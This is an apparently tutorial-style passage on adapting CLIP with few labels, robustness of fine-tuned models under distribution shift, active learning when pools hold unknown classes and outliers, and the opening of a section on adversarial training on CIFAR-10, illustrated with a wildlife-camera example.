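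### N classes, K examples

Researchers usually set few-shot problems in a form called N-way K-shot. The system gets K labelled pictures of each of N classes and must then label new pictures of those classes. Two labelled pictures each of pine martens, polecats and stoats make a 3-way 2-shot problem.

A simple method is to run the labelled pictures through a pretrained network, average the features of each class, and give a new picture the label of the class whose average is closest to its own features. Suppose the network produces only two features (the numbers are invented).

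| Species | First picture | Second picture | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pine marten | (8, 2) | (6, 4) | (7, 3) |
| Polecat | (3, 7) | (5, 5) | (4, 6) |
| Stoat | (1, 1) | (3, 3) | (2, 2) |

A new picture with the features (7, 5) lies 2.0 from the marten average, 3.2 from the polecat average and 5.8 from the stoat average, so the answer is "pine marten". If we had only the first marten picture and the second polecat picture, the distances would be 3.2 and 2.0, and the answer would be "polecat". The method depends on the pretrained features, so it can't separate martens from polecats if the network gives both the same features.

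### How CLIP classifies without task labels

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned its features from about 400 million pictures and their captions. It has two networks, an image encoder $g$ and a text encoder $h$, which turn a picture and a caption into lists of numbers of the same length. Training adjusts both encoders on batches of captioned pictures so that each picture's list is more similar to its own caption's list than to those of the other captions in the batch.

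To classify a picture $x$, we write a caption $s_j$ for each class, such as "a photo of a badger", and choose the class whose caption is most similar:

$$\arg\max_j\,\langle g(x),h(s_j)\rangle.$$

The angle brackets mean that we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. If the picture's list is (0.8, 0.6), the badger caption's is (0.6, 0.8) and the fox caption's is (1, 0), the similarities are 0.96 for badger and 0.80 for fox. Choosing the caption with the highest similarity is called zero-shot classification, because it uses no labelled pictures from the task. The rangers could add pine martens as another option by typing their name.

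The caption vectors act as the weights in a classifier's last layer, so CLIP starts with a usable last layer for any list of class names. Most pretrained networks need labelled pictures to train one.

### Four ways to add labels

The first way is to keep the image encoder fixed and train a new linear layer on its features, which researchers call linear probing.

The second is to learn the prompt, meaning the words around the class name. CoOp, one such method, replaces "a photo of a" with a series of number vectors and adjusts them until the labelled pictures match the right captions. As *FA* (2025) describes it, the input for class $c$ becomes $[\mathbf{v}_1,\ldots,\mathbf{v}_L,\mathbf{w}_c]$, where training changes the vectors $\mathbf{v}$ but not the class name $\mathbf{w}_c$. (Giving a language model worked examples in its prompt is a different technique, which changes no trained numbers.)

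The third way uses an adapter, a small addition to the fixed encoders. Tip-Adapter stores the features of the labelled pictures and raises each class's score according to how similar the new picture is to that class's stored examples. If a picture of a marten scores 5 for polecat and 4 for marten from the captions, and the stored examples add 1 for polecat and 3 for marten, the totals are 6 and 7, so the model correctly chooses marten.

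The last is full fine-tuning, which continues training on the labelled pictures and lets every weight in the image encoder change.

### The price of full fine-tuning

In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a large CLIP model on ImageNet's full training set, so their experiment shows the conflict when labels are plentiful. They tested the model on ImageNet and on five shifted sets, including the rebuilt test set, sketches, and paintings and sculptures of the same classes.

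Zero-shot CLIP scored 76.6% on ImageNet and averaged 73.4% on the shifted sets, which gives it high effective robustness. Full fine-tuning raised ImageNet accuracy to 86.2% but lowered the shifted average to 68.6%. Among the shifted sets, accuracy rose from 70.5% to 76.8% on the rebuilt ImageNet set, which closely resembles the original, but fell from 77.7% to 65.4% on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a standard network gets wrong. Training only a linear layer gave 85.2% on ImageNet and 72.6% on the shifted sets, which kept most of the ImageNet gain and lowered the shifted average by only 0.8 points.

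*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) found the same pattern across ten shifts and several pretrained networks. Full fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy on familiar data and 59.3% after the shift, while linear probing averaged 82.9% and 66.2%. The gap was largest for models trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings, where full fine-tuning reached 55.5% and linear probing 79.7%.

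### How features become distorted

Kumar and colleagues explain the loss with a small model, illustrated here with invented numbers. Each picture has two measurements, $x_1$ and $x_2$. In daylight $x_1$ varies but $x_2$ is 0, and at night $x_2$ varies too. The correct output is $3x_1+4x_2$. Pretraining has produced one feature, $0.6x_1+0.8x_2$, which the last layer multiplies by a number $v$. The feature is perfect, because $v=5$ gives the correct output for every picture.

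All the labelled pictures come from daytime. Linear probing changes only $v$, and fitting these pictures requires $0.6v=3$, so it gives $v=5$, which is also correct at night.

Full fine-tuning starts with an untrained last layer, say $v=0$, and changes $v$ and the feature together. Because $x_2$ is 0 in every training picture, the weight 0.8 doesn't change. With very small training steps, the weight 0.6 grows to 1.78 and $v$ to 1.68. Their product is 3, so the model is perfect by day. At night it multiplies $x_2$ by only $1.68\times0.8=1.34$, when it should multiply it by 4. Training has changed one part of the feature but not the other, which the paper calls distortion.

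For linear networks of this kind, Kumar and colleagues proved a lower bound on the error after the shift:

$$\sqrt{L_{ood}}\ \ge\ \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta_{\max}}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\|w_\star\|)}{(1+\|w_\star\|)^2}-\epsilon\right).$$

Here $L_{ood}$ is the average squared error, $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ measures how much the shifted inputs vary in the direction where they vary least, and $\cos\theta_{\max}$ measures how far the features depend on directions missing from the training data. There are $k$ features, $\|w_\star\|$ is the length of the correct weight vector, and $\epsilon$ is the error in the pretrained features. The term $\varphi$ is larger when the last layer starts further from the correct one, $v_\star$. With a single feature, $\varphi^2=|(v_0v_\star)^2-v_\star^4|$, where $v_0$ is the starting value.

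In the example, $\cos\theta_{\max}$ is 0.8, $\|w_\star\|$ is 5, $\varphi$ is 25 and $\epsilon$ is 0. If shifted inputs vary by one unit in each direction, the lower bound on the error is 0.56 and the actual error is 2.66. The bound is loose, but it holds throughout training, so stopping early can't bring the error below 0.56.

The remedy is to find a good last layer by linear probing, then start full fine-tuning from it. In the example, the fine-tuning stage changes nothing, because $v=5$ already fits the daytime pictures. On the real datasets, this two-stage method averaged 85.7% accuracy on familiar data and 68.9% after the shift, both higher than linear probing or full fine-tuning achieved alone.

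Other measurements partly support the explanation. In one animal dataset, full fine-tuning moved the features of familiar pictures by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted pictures by 0.0167. The two-stage method moved both about a twentieth as far. However, under the theory, full fine-tuning should have moved the shifted features much less than the familiar ones. Early stopping didn't solve the problem in practice either. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the shifted test pictures to choose the stopping point, full fine-tuning reached only 61.3% accuracy, against 67.1% for linear probing.

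The conflict arises only when the pretrained features are good and the shift is large. With an older pretrained network whose features were worse, full fine-tuning was more accurate than linear probing after the shift, at 71% to 66%. It was also more accurate on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 set, at 92.3% to 82.7%, because those pictures are so similar to the originals.

### Averaging old and new weights

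A poor starting layer can't be the whole explanation. Wortsman and colleagues started full fine-tuning from CLIP's caption-based last layer, which was already good, and the model still lost nearly 5 points under shift. Their remedy, WiSE-FT, works after fine-tuning. It takes the original weights $\theta_0$ and the fine-tuned weights $\theta_1$ and averages each pair:

$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1.$$

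If a weight was 0.2 before fine-tuning and is 0.6 after, then $\alpha=0.5$ makes it 0.4. The result is one network of the same size, so it takes no longer to run. These are the results for the large CLIP model:

| $\alpha$ | ImageNet | Average of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| 0.25 | 84.2% | 77.1% |
| 0.5 | 86.8% | 76.9% |
| 0.75 | 87.0% | 74.1% |
| 1 (fully fine-tuned) | 86.2% | 68.6% |

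At 0.5, the averaged model beats both of the models it combines on both tests. This is surprising because averaging two separately trained networks usually gives one that does no better than guessing. Averaging seems to work here because fine-tuning starts from the original weights and stays in a region where weights between those of the two models also give low error. It is not yet known why the region has this shape.

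The benefit is easier to understand when only the last layer has changed, since averaging the weights then gives the same result as averaging the outputs. Suppose that for a photo of a badger in fog, the original model scores badger 6 and fox 2, while the fine-tuned model scores them 3 and 4. The averages are 4.5 and 3, so the combined model correctly picks badger, because the original model favored badger by more than the fine-tuned model favored fox. For a clear picture of a fox, the fine-tuned model would be the more confident one. Wortsman and colleagues found that the original model was indeed more confident under distribution shift and the fine-tuned model more confident on ImageNet.

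Averaging also makes the choice of training settings less risky. Two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other, but their accuracies under shift differed by as much as 8 points. An engineer testing only on ordinary images couldn't have told which setting was better under shift.

The size of the effect varies between experiments. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model on ImageNet, which raised target accuracy from 63.4% to 74.9% and lowered accuracy under shift by less than a point. Averaging then raised accuracy under shift by 1.5 points but lowered ImageNet accuracy by 4.7, a much worse trade-off than in the table above. Robust accuracy was about 9% for all three models, so neither pretraining nor averaging protected them from adversarial perturbations.

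Later methods try to improve the trade-off. *Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026) edits the fine-tuned weights before averaging them and reports a better result on every shift it tested. FLYP fine-tunes by matching pictures with captions, as CLIP did in pretraining. *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging* (2026) credits FLYP with state-of-the-art robustness, but in *The Geometry of Robustness* it scored 55.3% under shift, compared with 56.6% for ordinary fine-tuning.

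### When labels are really scarce

Most of these experiments used tens of thousands of labels or more. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with much smaller training sets. These had 1, 5 or about 13 pictures per class for ImageNet, about 1,400 to 26,000 pictures in all for the wildlife cameras of iWildCam, and 1,500 to 15,000 per class for the tissue patches of Camelyon17. The table gives average accuracy on familiar and shifted data, in percent. DINO is a network pretrained on ImageNet pictures without their labels.

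| Method | ImageNet | iWildCam | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 67.9 / 57.4 | 9.7 / 16.8 | 50.5 / 51.6 |
| New linear layer on CLIP | 50.8 / 27.5 | 23.8 / 19.1 | 84.9 / 77.3 |
| New linear layer on DINO | 56.7 / 22.0 | 27.4 / 19.8 | 86.9 / 84.3 |

On ImageNet, training a new layer on the few labels gave worse results than ignoring them. The new layer discards what the model learned from captions and has to relearn 1,000 classes from a few pictures each, so it loses 17 points on familiar data and 30 under shift. But on wildlife camera and tissue images, the captions help little, and even a modest number of labels helps a great deal. On both, the smaller DINO pretraining gave better results than CLIP.

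WiSE-FT with CLIP was the only remedy that helped on all three datasets at every training size. For Camelyon17, though, Singh and colleagues report using $\alpha=1$, which in the formula above means the fine-tuned model with no averaging, so that result is weak evidence for averaging. The evidence on wildlife cameras is mixed. Using the full training set, Wortsman and colleagues raised the score at new camera sites from 39.9 to 46.1 on a measure that weights every species equally. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) found no benefit there and attributes this to CLIP's poor zero-shot performance. The rangers can find out with little effort whether averaging helps on their own cameras, because trying another $\alpha$ requires no new training, only some labelled pictures from a site the model hasn't seen.

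Prompts and adapters seem to avoid the conflict when CLIP's pre-training covered the subject. *Training-Only Heterogeneous Image-Patch-Text Graph Supervision for Advancing Few-Shot Learning Adapters* (2026) compares several of them. CoOp raised accuracy from 66.7% to 71.5% on ImageNet and from 57.2% to 59.3% on average over four shifted sets. MaPLe, which learns prompts for both encoders, reached 70.7% on ImageNet and 60.3% on the shifted sets. The paper attributes its own method's similar result to fixed encoders and to keeping the zero-shot scores in the final answer. Consistent with this, *A3B2* (2026) finds that fine-tuning the image encoder on few examples can harm accuracy under shift. However, prompts and adapters improve accuracy on the target data less than full fine-tuning does with many labels.

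Few-shot accuracy also doesn't show how fine-tuning affects classes that had no labelled examples. *SD-LoRA* (2026), which trains small additional matrices alongside CLIP's own weights, reports accuracy on trained and new classes separately. The method isn't always the most accurate on trained classes, but it consistently balances the two better than the methods it is compared with. In *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026), a model fine-tuned on one collection of birds scored 91.1% on it and 71.6% on birds from another collection. Averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones at $\alpha=0.5$ recovered much of the lost ability, raising accuracy on the other collection to 82.3% without reducing accuracy on the first, which was 91.5%.

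### What pretraining explains

CLIP may do well on sketches and paintings simply because it saw many of them in pretraining.

Two experiments removed different sets of pictures from CLIP's pretraining data. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed those that resembled the test pictures more closely than ImageNet's training pictures do. The retrained models lost little accuracy and remained far more robust than ImageNet models of equal accuracy, so CLIP hadn't merely memorised near-copies. Mayilvahanan and colleagues objected that this leaves many other sketches and paintings in the data. They trained a classifier to separate natural photographs from such renditions, then trained CLIP on 57 million natural photographs alone, and it did much worse on renditions.

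These results are compatible, because CLIP seems to need sketches in its pretraining data but doesn't need a similar sketch of a badger. Kumar and colleagues' theory similarly assumes that pretraining has covered the kinds of input found both before and after the shift. Fog is common in web photographs, so CLIP probably has useful features for a foggy badger. It is less useful for kinds of images that are rare on the web. In *Inductive Visual Logic for Few-Shot Out-Of-Distribution Adaptation in VLMs* (2026), zero-shot CLIP scored 12.3% on retinal scans and 13.5% on defect maps of silicon wafers. Adding one labelled example per class with Tip-Adapter raised these scores to 32.9% and 36.8%, which are still poor. On pictures of Pokémon characters, the same method lowered the score from 42.5% to 36.1%.

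### Unknown classes after fine-tuning

Zero-shot CLIP can also detect images from unknown classes. It compares an image with the captions of all the known classes and rejects the image if no caption stands out as a match. Ming and Li (2023) found that learning prompts from a few examples improved this detection, provided that a suitable score was used to decide which images to reject (*How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?*).

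The improvement may not extend beyond the classes used for tuning. *Knowledge Regularized Negative Feature Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that detection gets significantly worse when the known classes or their style differ from those in the tuning data. Suppose the rangers tune prompts on their twenty species and later add otters by name. The detector might then have trouble telling otters from unknown animals, even if it still does well with a tuned species such as badgers. The paper links the drop to weaker responses to the object in the picture, which suggests that tuning has erased some of what CLIP learned in pretraining.

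More labels don't reliably make a detector better at rejecting unfamiliar pictures. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that one few-shot detector wrongly accepted more pictures after training on four examples per class than after training on one. But the test counts sketches and paintings of known classes as pictures to reject, so the result can't show whether four examples make a detector worse at rejecting unknown classes, such as raccoon dogs.

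*OSLoPrompt* (2025) studies few labels, new conditions and unknown classes together. It finds that existing prompt methods do poorly with one example per class and are imprecise on unknowns that closely resemble a known class. Its method generates artificial examples of such unknowns and trains prompts to label them "unknown". The rangers could do something similar with real pictures of raccoon dogs and other likely visitors, but they should keep some back for testing. Any change to the prompts, adapter or weights changes the scores, so they would need to set the rejection threshold again.

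## Active learning when the pool contains unusable examples

Few-shot experiments usually draw their labelled pictures at random, whereas in active learning the model selects pictures to be labelled from an unlabelled pool. A wildlife camera's pool also includes sheep, umbrellas and blurs, which don't help a classifier distinguish the species it is meant to identify. The usual selection rules tend to select these pictures over useful ones.

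### One round by hand

The standard loop has four steps.

1. Engineers train a model on a small labelled set, the seed set.
2. A selection rule scores every picture in the pool.
3. A person labels the pictures with the best scores.
4. The engineers retrain the model with the new labels and return to step 2, until the labelling budget runs out.

The uncertainty rule picks the picture whose highest class probability is lowest. The margin rule picks the one with the smallest gap between its two highest probabilities. Coverage rules don't use the probabilities and are designed to spread the labelled pictures across the pool. A simple version picks the picture whose features are farthest from those of its nearest labelled picture.

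Suppose the classifier knows martens, polecats and stoats, the pool holds four pictures, and the ranger will label one (the numbers are invented).

| Picture | Marten | Polecat | Stoat | Margin | Distance to nearest labelled picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.84 | 1 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 2 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 3 |
| D | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 7 |

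The uncertainty rule picks C, the margin rule picks B and the coverage rule picks D. The ranger finds that B is a polecat half hidden by bracken, C is a sheep and D is an umbrella. Only the margin rule obtained a useful label, and that was partly luck. If the network had placed the sheep midway between marten and polecat, the margin rule would have picked it, as the uncertainty rule did.

### Eight rules that couldn't beat random choice

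In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested active learning on visual question answering, in which a model receives a picture and a question about it, such as "What is on the shelf?", and chooses an answer from a fixed list. The VQA-2 dataset supplied a pool of 400,000 questions written by people, with 3,130 possible answers, and the GQA dataset supplied 900,000 computer-generated questions. The team also built two small datasets, about sports and food, with 20 possible answers each, to check whether the size of the task was the obstacle. Their five models ranged from logistic regression to LXMERT, a large network pretrained on pictures and text.

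The researchers compared eight selection rules with random choice. Every question already had an answer, which they hid until a rule selected that question. Runs started with between 5% and 50% of the pool labelled, and each round added another 10%.

Almost no selection rule beat random choice. On the sports questions, the uncertainty rule gave one older model a slight advantage, but every rule tested with LXMERT did worse than random. The usual explanations didn't account for this. Larger seed sets helped a little, but not enough. Coverage rules, which avoid filling a batch with near-duplicates, did no better than the others, and neither did rules that estimate uncertainty more carefully by running the network several times with random parts switched off. The cause may lie in the data, because doubling the number of labelled VQA-2 questions from 200,000 to 400,000 raised accuracy by only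 2 points.

### Finding the questions that models can't learn

To find which questions were responsible, Karamcheti and colleagues trained a model on the whole labelled pool. After each pass through the data, they recorded the model's confidence in the correct answer to every question. They then drew a dataset map, which plots the model's average confidence on each question against how much that confidence varied between passes.

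Suppose a model's confidence for "What colour is the bus?" goes from 0.3 to 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 over four passes. The average is 0.65 and the standard deviation is 0.23, so the model is learning the answer. For "What is the word on the wall?", its confidence goes from 0.05 to 0.10, 0.10 and 0.15. The average is 0.10 and the standard deviation is 0.04, so the model has learned almost nothing.

Between 25% and 30% of the questions were in this second corner of the map, where confidence was low and hardly changed. Wrong labels were too rare to explain so many. In a random sample of 100, every question belonged to a recognisable group. In VQA-2, these questions required reading text in the picture or knowing something it didn't show. In GQA, they were ambiguous or needed several steps of reasoning. The paper calls them collective outliers because a single one may look unremarkable while the group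 differs from the rest of the data.

The selection rules chose these hard questions first and easier ones only when the hard ones ran short, whereas random selection chose both in proportion to their numbers. A model that can't read stays unsure about questions on text no matter how many labelled examples it has, so the uncertainty rule keeps choosing more of them. Coverage rules also keep choosing these questions, because the model doesn't learn useful features for them and they continue to look different from everything already labelled.

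The team then removed the questions with the lowest product of average confidence and variability and ran active learning again. When they removed half the pool, active learning was up to two to three times as label-efficient as random choice. The advantage was smaller when they removed 25% and smaller still at 10%. This supports the explanation, but removing half the pool must also have taken out many questions outside the unlearnable corner, which held only 25–30%, and some of the gain may come from that. The map also can't be used as a filter in practice, because drawing it requires the answers to every question in the pool.

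### Why unknown classes attract labels

Unlike the unlearnable questions, a picture of a sheep in the marten project has no correct answer on the list. Many detectors reject a picture because the classifier is unsure about it, and the uncertainty rule sends the same picture to the ranger for the same reason. So the more reliably low confidence indicates an unknown animal, the more pictures of unknown animals this rule sends to the ranger for labeling.

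In *Active Learning for Open-set Annotation*, Ning, Zhao and colleagues (2022) measured the waste on three image collections in which only 20–40% of the classes were known. They tracked precision, the share of each batch that belonged to known classes, and recall, the share of the pool's known-class images found so far. In most cases, the uncertainty rule and BALD, which selects examples on which repeated runs of the network disagree, produced less accurate classifiers than random choice.

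To deal with unusable examples, LfOSA trains two networks. One is the classifier that the user wants, and the other is a detector with an extra output for "unknown", trained on everything labelled so far, including the examples the annotator rejected. For each known class, LfOSA takes the pictures that the detector assigns to it and records the detector's highest output for each picture. It fits two overlapping bell curves to these values, one for high values and one for low, and calculates the probability that each picture belongs to the high group. It then sends the pictures with the highest probabilities to the annotator.

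With two known classes out of ten in CIFAR-10, LfOSA's recall was on average 68.8 points higher than that of random selection. By the tenth round it had found 96.7% of the known-class pictures, and its precision dropped to 20% because so few were left. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, classification accuracy was about 12% to 20% better than with other active learning methods. Accuracy fell rapidly when the detector was no longer trained on rejected pictures, so those labels were still of some use.

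### Purity against informativeness

LfOSA chooses the pictures that most clearly show a known class, which the classifier may already label correctly. Park, Shin and colleagues (2022) call this conflict the purity-informativeness dilemma in *Meta-Query-Net*. Purity is the share of known-class pictures in a batch, and informativeness is how much their labels would improve the classifier.

Suppose each picture is scored from 0 to 1 on both, and the system ranks pictures by a weighted average of the two scores (the numbers are again invented).

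| Picture | Purity | Informativeness | 80% weight on purity | Equal weights | 20% weight on purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary polecat | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Half-hidden polecat | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Sheep | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.76 |

The half-hidden polecat is picked only when the weights are equal, but no fixed weighting is right for every pool and round. Meta-Query-Net (MQ-Net) therefore learns how to combine the scores. After each round, the new labels show which pictures were unknown and how badly the classifier did on the others. From these, a small network learns to rank pictures by the classifier's error, with the error on unknown pictures counted as zero. Its weights can't be negative, so a picture that scores higher on both purity and informativeness always ranks higher.

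Park and colleagues tested it over ten rounds with different shares of unknowns in the pool. The table gives final accuracy in percent when 10% or 60% of the pool was unknown. CCAL and SIMILAR are earlier methods that favour purity.

| Selection rule | CIFAR-100, 10% / 60% | ImageNet subset, 10% / 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 60.9 / 47.4 | 62.7 / 48.2 |
| Uncertainty | 62.8 / 45.4 | 63.6 / 45.0 |
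| Coverage | 63.8 / 48.3 | 63.6 / 49.0 |
| CCAL | 61.2 / 50.2 | 61.7 / 51.2 |
| SIMILAR | 60.1 / 50.6 | 63.9 / 52.8 |
| MQ-Net | 66.4 / 52.8 | 65.4 / 54.1 |

Uncertainty sampling beats random selection when the pool has few unknowns but does worse than random selection when it has many. CCAL and SIMILAR help most in pools with many unknowns. MQ-Net gave more weight to informativeness in later rounds and more to purity in pools with more unknowns. It performed best in every test, beating the second-best method by between 0.3% and 4.4%. The paper's headline improvement of 20.14% compares MQ-Net with the weakest method in one of the hardest tests.

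The right balance also depends on how much effort it takes to dismiss an unknown. In a CIFAR-10 test with 40% unknowns, the uncertainty rule reached about 91% accuracy when an unknown took half as much effort to label as a known picture, and 80% when it took four times as much. CCAL fell only from 90% to 87% over the same range. A ranger can dismiss an umbrella at a glance, so a few umbrellas matter little, but an unfamiliar animal that she has to send to a zoologist takes much more effort.

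### Skipping the extreme outliers

Mundt, Hong and colleagues (2020), in *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks*, propose a rule for pools that also contain corrupted images. Like OpenMax, their method turns a picture's distance from each known class into an outlier probability. For distance $d$ it is

$$\Omega(d)=1-\exp\left[-\left(\frac{|d-\tau|}{\lambda}\right)^{\kappa}\right],$$

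where $\tau$, $\lambda$ and $\kappa$ are fitted to the training pictures. The system uses the lowest value over all known classes, and asks about pictures between, for example, 0.5 and 0.95. Those below the range are too similar to pictures it already has, and those above it are likely to be noise.

With $\tau=0$, $\lambda=2$ and $\kappa=2$, a typical polecat at distance 1 has an outlier probability of 0.22, a half-hidden one at distance 2 has 0.63, and a picture garbled by a failing sensor at distance 4 has 0.98. Only the half-hidden polecat falls within the limits. A rule that selected the most distant example would have chosen the garbled picture. The limits are less useful against near unknowns, since a raccoon dog could easily fall within them. They could also exclude a badger in very thick fog.

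### Asking about the unknowns on purpose

All these methods treat a label spent on an unknown class as a loss. Meyer and Drummond (2019), in *The Importance of Metric Learning for Robotic Vision*, have a different goal. Their robot should learn the new kinds of object around it, so it asks a person about them. They train a network to place pictures of the same class close together, and then choose the picture $u$ with the highest ratio

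$$r(u)=\frac{\sum_j \exp(-|u-u_j|^2/2\sigma^2)}{\sum_k \exp(-|u-c_k|^2/2\sigma^2)}.$$

The top adds up the picture's closeness to the other unlabelled pictures $u_j$, and the bottom adds up its closeness to the labelled pictures $c_k$. The setting $\sigma$ controls how quickly closeness fades with distance. If raccoon dogs visit often, one of their pictures might score 12 on top and 0.5 below, a ratio of 24. A badger might score 30 and 25, a ratio of 1.2, because the rangers have already labelled many badgers. A single umbrella might score 0.3 and 0.1, a ratio of 3. The system would ask the rangers about the raccoon dog first, and their answer would help name many pictures.

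Meyer and Drummond tested this on pictures of cars, flowers and birds, with half the classes in each collection unknown at the start. On the cars, when people labelled less than 10% of the new pictures, the ratio rule beat the next best method by an average of 16.3%. Their network did better with randomly chosen pictures than an ordinary classifier did with the uncertainty rule, so the network's features accounted for much of the benefit.

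Labels for unknowns can even help with the known classes. In a pilot experiment in *Revisiting Unknowns* (2026), Zong, Chi and colleagues trained a network on 40 known classes of CIFAR-100 and gave it the true names of labelled pictures from the other 60. This improved accuracy on the known classes, whereas putting all the unknowns into a single "unknown" class could reduce it. A ranger who has already opened the picture should therefore write "sheep" or "umbrella" instead of "other". Annotators don't always do this, so the paper's method groups the rejected pictures by their features in a fixed CLIP model and treats the groups as additional classes. *LEGO-Learn* (2024) describes a compromise called PAL, which deliberately includes some likely unknowns in every round to improve both the classifier and the detector.

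### Small and large budgets need opposite rules

Even a pool without unknowns can defeat the uncertainty rule if labels are scarce. Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, explain this with a model in which 80% of the data is easy to learn and 20% is hard. If $m$ is the number of labels, in arbitrary units, and the engineers draw them at random, the error is

$$0.8\,e^{-0.8m}+0.2\,e^{-0.1\times0.2m}.$$

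A little more labelling effort reduces the error at a rate of $0.8e^{-0.8m}$ if it goes to the easy part and $0.02e^{-0.02m}$ if it goes to the hard part. At $m=1$ these rates are 0.36 and 0.02, so labelling easy examples reduces the error far more. The rates are equal at about $m=4.7$, and by $m=10$ they are 0.0003 and 0.016, so labelling hard examples reduces it more.

TypiClust was designed for small labelling budgets. It learns features from the unlabelled pool, divides the pictures into clusters, and picks the most typical picture from each of the largest clusters that contain no labels yet. A picture is typical if its 20 nearest neighbours are close to it. With ten labelled CIFAR-10 pictures chosen this way, a method that also trains on unlabelled pictures reached 93.2% accuracy, an improvement of 39.4% over random choice. The other active learning rules did no better than random choice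 at such small budgets, but they outperformed TypiClust at large ones.

Poor uncertainty estimates do not fully explain why choosing uncertain examples works badly when the budget is small. Hacohen and colleagues found the same problem on CIFAR-10 even when they took the uncertainty scores from a network trained on all the labels. The uncertainty rule can also fail with a large budget. Karamcheti and colleagues found no benefit from it even with 200,000 questions already labelled. The point at which to switch rules varies between tasks. *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023) offers a procedure, SelectAL, for testing which kind of rule suits the current budget.

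Selecting typical examples should keep a single picture of an umbrella out of the first batch. But pictures of a flock of sheep that walks past the camera every morning would form a large, dense cluster, and TypiClust would select one of them for labeling.

### Starting from a pretrained model

A pretrained image-text model can remove some of those sheep before anyone has labelled a picture. *OpenPath* (2025) does this for tissue images, using GPT-4 to list other tissue types that might appear in the pool besides the known ones. The image-text model then matches every image with one of the known or suggested names. OpenPath keeps the images matched with a known name, sorts them into clusters and sends the image nearest the centre of each cluster for labelling. The rangers could add "a sheep" and "an umbrella" to their list of captions in the same way. But the filter depends on how well the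 model can match images with names in the subject at hand, and ordinary CLIP did little better than guessing on Camelyon17's tissue patches.

Active learning should still be compared with random choice when the features are stronger. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) warns that selection rules can do no better than random choice, or worse, when there are few initial labels, batches are large or the data shift. It recommends repeated random runs because the reported accuracy of random choice differs by as much as 13% between studies that use the same dataset and settings. A useful summary is the number of labels that active learning needs divided by the number that random choice needs for the same accuracy. If the rangers need 300 labels instead of 500, the ratio is 0.6. For one rule based only on diversity, the ratio was 1.0, so it saved no labels.

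The rangers can estimate this figure without labelling anything new. They can hide the labels of their existing pictures, as Karamcheti and colleagues did, and compare each rule with random choice over several runs. They should leave the sheep, umbrellas and garbled pictures in the pool, because testing on the cleaned collection would overstate how well the uncertainty rule will work in use.

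## Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and its price in accuracy

Even if the rangers choose well which pictures to label, the developer can still alter image files so that the model mistakes badgers for foxes. An ordinary network can classify nearly every unaltered picture correctly and fail on every altered one. The most widely used protection is adversarial training, in which the model trains on inputs perturbed to maximise its error. Researchers have studied it most closely on CIFAR-10, whose pictures are only 32 by 32 pixels. In the usual test, the attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

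### An attack inside the training loop

Ordinary training looks for network weights $\theta$ that make the average loss $L$ small. Madry and his colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), replaced the loss on each picture with the loss on the worst permitted version of it:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big].$$

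The inner maximisation is the attack, which uses projected gradient descent, and the outer minimisation is the training.

1. Start from a random change $\delta$ within the limit.
2. Calculate the gradient, which shows how the loss would respond to a change in each colour value.
3. Move every value by a fixed step in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. Trim any change that exceeds the limit, and return to step 2.

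The CIFAR-10 experiments used an attack with seven steps of size 2 and a limit of 8 on the change to each pixel value. Seven steps can move a value by up to 14, so the search can cross most of the range from −8 to 8 wherever it starts. Training then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss on the altered picture under its correct label, and the next attack targets the updated network.

Such small changes do so much damage because their effects add up over the many values in a picture. Suppose the score for "badger" moves by 0.001 when any one value moves by one step. Changing one value by 8 steps lowers the score by at most 0.008, but changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8 steps, each in its harmful direction, lowers it by 24.6.

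The paper calls the resulting robustness on CIFAR-10 significant but "still far from satisfactory". *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the usual ten-step attack multiplies the computation needed for each round of training by nine. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) notes that no theorem shows that a network trained this way will resist attacks on new images.

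### Two kinds of error in TRADES

TRADES, a method from 2019, starts by splitting robust error into two parts:

$$R_{rob}=R_{nat}+R_{bdy}.$$

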